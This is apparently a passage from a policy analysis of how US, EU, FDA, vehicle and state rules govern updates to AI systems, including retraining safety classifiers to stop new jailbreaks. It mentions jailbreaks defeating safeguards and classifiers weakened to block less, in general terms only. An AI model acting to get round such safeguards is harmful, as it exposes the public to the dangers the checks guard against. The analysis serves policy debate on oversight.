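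The rules are also due to change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The directive previously had no fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was September 3, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

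Tan also relays a Washington Post account of UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that month. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats cut several passages from a legally non-binding draft. Those passages would have required AI weapons to work predictably and reliably, and people to review targets chosen by AI before a strike. The 2023 directive contains similar provisions. The diplomats' edits don't show what the revised directive will contain, but if the Pentagon dropped the reliability standard, officials could review every update on time and still approve unreliable ones.

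### Medical devices and plans of permitted changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a new application when a maker significantly changes an authorised medical device. This requirement suits a pacemaker better than an AI model that its maker expects to retrain. The FDA therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance on these plans for devices with AI.

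In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and install them, and assesses their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* describes the result as advance approval, which replaces a separate authorisation for each significant change. Changes outside the plan can still require a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*.

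Suppose a program looks for strokes on brain scans, and its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners. The plan might allow the maker to retrain the program on images from those scanners and send the new version straight to hospitals, provided it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If the maker also wants the program to find tumours, the maker has to apply again because the program would have a new purpose.

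A maker can often predict drift, such as the arrival of new scanners, but it can't describe next year's attack in a plan written today. The plan could instead describe how the maker would respond, such as by retraining an input filter on examples of any new attack, with fixed limits on how many genuine scans the filter may reject. The FDA would then approve the tests without knowing the attack. But a new attack may exploit something those tests don't measure.

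Under the FDA's guidance on software changes, a manufacturer usually doesn't need a new application for a change that strengthens a device's cybersecurity and has no other effect on it. Replacing a weak password check would qualify. A retrained filter is a harder case because it may start rejecting scans that doctors need.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Once they do, the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) will have to complete a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. This checks the system against requirements that include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

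A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which means either a change to its intended purpose or a change that affects its compliance and that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications. This gives European providers something close to the FDA's plan.

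For most high-risk uses, the provider does the assessment itself. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many products that already need independent certification, such as medical devices. A new assessment may therefore mean several weeks of waiting for one company and a few days of internal work for another.

The definition is awkward for security fixes, because a fix that makes a system harder to attack affects its compliance with the cybersecurity requirement. Read literally, the definition would require a new assessment for an unplanned improvement as well as an unplanned deterioration. A provider can avoid this problem by including security retraining in its original plan. In an emergency, a national authority can let a provider put a system into use before the assessment is complete, for reasons such as public security or protecting life.

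General-purpose models need no approval before release or after an update. Providers of the most capable ones have to evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, also requires a company to update its risk report on a model if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. New tools, further training or a serious incident could all undermine that case. If the company makes the change deliberately, it has to finish reassessing the risks before release. A jailbreak that defeats the safeguards described in the report could also require the company to update the report, even though the model hasn't changed.

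### Vehicle software

UN Regulation 156 relies mainly on approving the carmaker's process for updating software. A carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its software update management system. Under that system, staff have to identify which vehicles an update is for, check that it is compatible, record the versions involved and work out whether it affects any approved function.

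An update to the music player can then go out without further permission. If an update affects approved braking or steering, the carmaker has to notify the authority, which decides whether the existing approval still covers the vehicle or more tests are necessary. The regulation also requires the vehicle to verify that an update is authentic and, if an over-the-air installation fails, to return to the previous version or reach a safe state.

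The regulation has no separate emergency approval route, so a carmaker with an urgent braking fix must rely on the authority to act quickly. For other updates, much depends on whether the carmaker's staff correctly judge what an update affects, which is hard if the update retrains a neural network that several functions share.

### State laws and the developers' own rules

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. They must also publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's law in most respects.

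The California law leaves developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a report. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its own published rules, but a developer that sets a high threshold can make many updates without reporting on them. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons.

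Both states also require reports of serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California shortens its limit to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A jailbreak that harms nobody wouldn't normally count as an incident in California.

The developers' frameworks contain broader reasons to look again, but no outside approval:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that took effect in February 2026, relies on regular risk reports, which the company plans to publish every three to six months. These cover the models and the measures that protect them.
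- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, requires a new review if a significant change in how the company deploys a model makes the earlier reports unreliable. Evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected also leads to a review. An internal group advises, and the company's leaders decide.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses a safety case, which is a written argument that a model's risks are acceptable. The company can revise the case and the safeguards if monitoring after release shows a need.

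OpenAI's rule is the most useful of the three for a new jailbreak, because it makes failing safeguards a reason for review in themselves. A schedule like Anthropic's catches gradual changes that no single event would reveal. But a jailbreak can spread widely in three months, so Anthropic also needs the faster commitments it made after the Fable 5 dispute.

### A classifier retrained in two days

Suppose engineers retrain a classifier in two days to stop a new attack and leave the model unchanged. What happens next depends mostly on where the classifier works:

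| Where the classifier works | What the developer needs before release | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| A public AI assistant | No government approval | An updated risk report in the EU, and notice of any serious incident |
| The same assistant in US military use | Government approval if the change is material | Loss of the contract after repeated breaches |
| A medical device whose plan covers the retraining | A pass on the planned tests | Records of the change |
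| A medical device without such a plan | FDA clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Nothing further if it only strengthens security |
| A high-risk system in the EU | A new assessment if the change was unplanned and affects compliance | Updated technical documents |
| A car under UN Regulation 156 | The authority's agreement if it affects an approved function | A record of the new version |
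| An autonomous weapon | Safety tests, plus senior approval if the change falls outside the original one | Continued monitoring |

The military row comes from the June memorandum. The White House wants contracts or other means to ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't define a material change. The model's weights haven't changed in this example, but officials could reasonably call the new classifier a material change if it starts blocking requests to scan networks, because a military cyber team could suddenly lose a tool.

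The team might then have to keep using the old classifier, with its vulnerability, while the public gets the fixed version. A supplier could avoid this with the equivalent of a change control plan for a military assistant, in which the supplier and the government agree in advance on the kinds of classifier update the supplier may install and the tests each must pass.

The need for new approval can also depend on whether AI did the retraining. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026, requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used to write or test the software. Under such a rule, AI agents like Sangfor's could still prepare an update overnight, but a person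 would probably have to approve the finished version as well as confirm the threat.

If the engineers retrain the classifier to block less, as Anthropic did with its biology classifier in August, the model is again unchanged, so a developer whose criteria under California's law cover only the model would have nothing to report. Yet the update could expose the public to more danger than many changes to the weights. The EU's code of practice handles this case better, because its test is whether the company's argument for accepting the risks still holds. Safeguards are part of that argument, so weakening one can require a new assessment before release.

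### Whether approval should come first

On September 28, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo meant to reduce delays in approving equipment for stopping enemy drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders are to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using the equipment. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals while others finish the paperwork. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information they need. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation.

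The memo also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They must use each other's test results and approvals. Reusing them saves time and adds little risk if the two services run the same configuration. It is riskier with AI, because two units may use a product with the same name but different models or sensor software. Hegseth had issued a corrected copy of the memo by November 10 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

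Delaying repairs for review can leave a system exposed much of the time when attackers keep adapting. If they again need 30 days on average to break each repair, a two-day repair leaves the system exposed about 6% of the time. Adding a ten-day review to every repair raises this to 29%, and a 30-day review raises it to 52%. Stopgaps would limit the harm during the review but would inconvenience users.

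Supporters of stronger checks are most worried about weapons. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill with rules on autonomous weapons that emphasise human judgement and responsibility. The rules follow language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

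NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety tests with Congress. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, argues that the law isn't keeping up with AI and that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". These measures wouldn't require anyone to approve each update. Their main advantage over the directive is that a defence secretary couldn't rewrite them without Congress.

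The National Academies committee called for an operational test before each substantive update to a lethal system, which is closer to prior approval. The faulty updates from CrowdStrike and OpenAI are also reasons for outside checks. A reviewer might have asked CrowdStrike why nobody had tested the 21st field, or OpenAI why it overruled its expert testers. But a reviewer who relied on the companies' own test results might have approved both updates.

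A review delays every update but prevents harm only from the faulty ones. If one update in 50 is seriously faulty and reviewers catch them all, the review is worth having when a faulty update does more than 50 times as much harm as delaying one update. If reviewers catch only half, the faulty update must do more than 100 times as much harm. The review will often not be worth having for a hosted classifier, because engineers can release a fix to a few users and withdraw it within minutes. Prior approval is easier to justify for a targeting system, even in wartime, because a faulty update can kill people before anyone notices. For cases in between, Hegseth's time-limited approvals are a sensible compromise if someone finishes the tests before the approvals expire.
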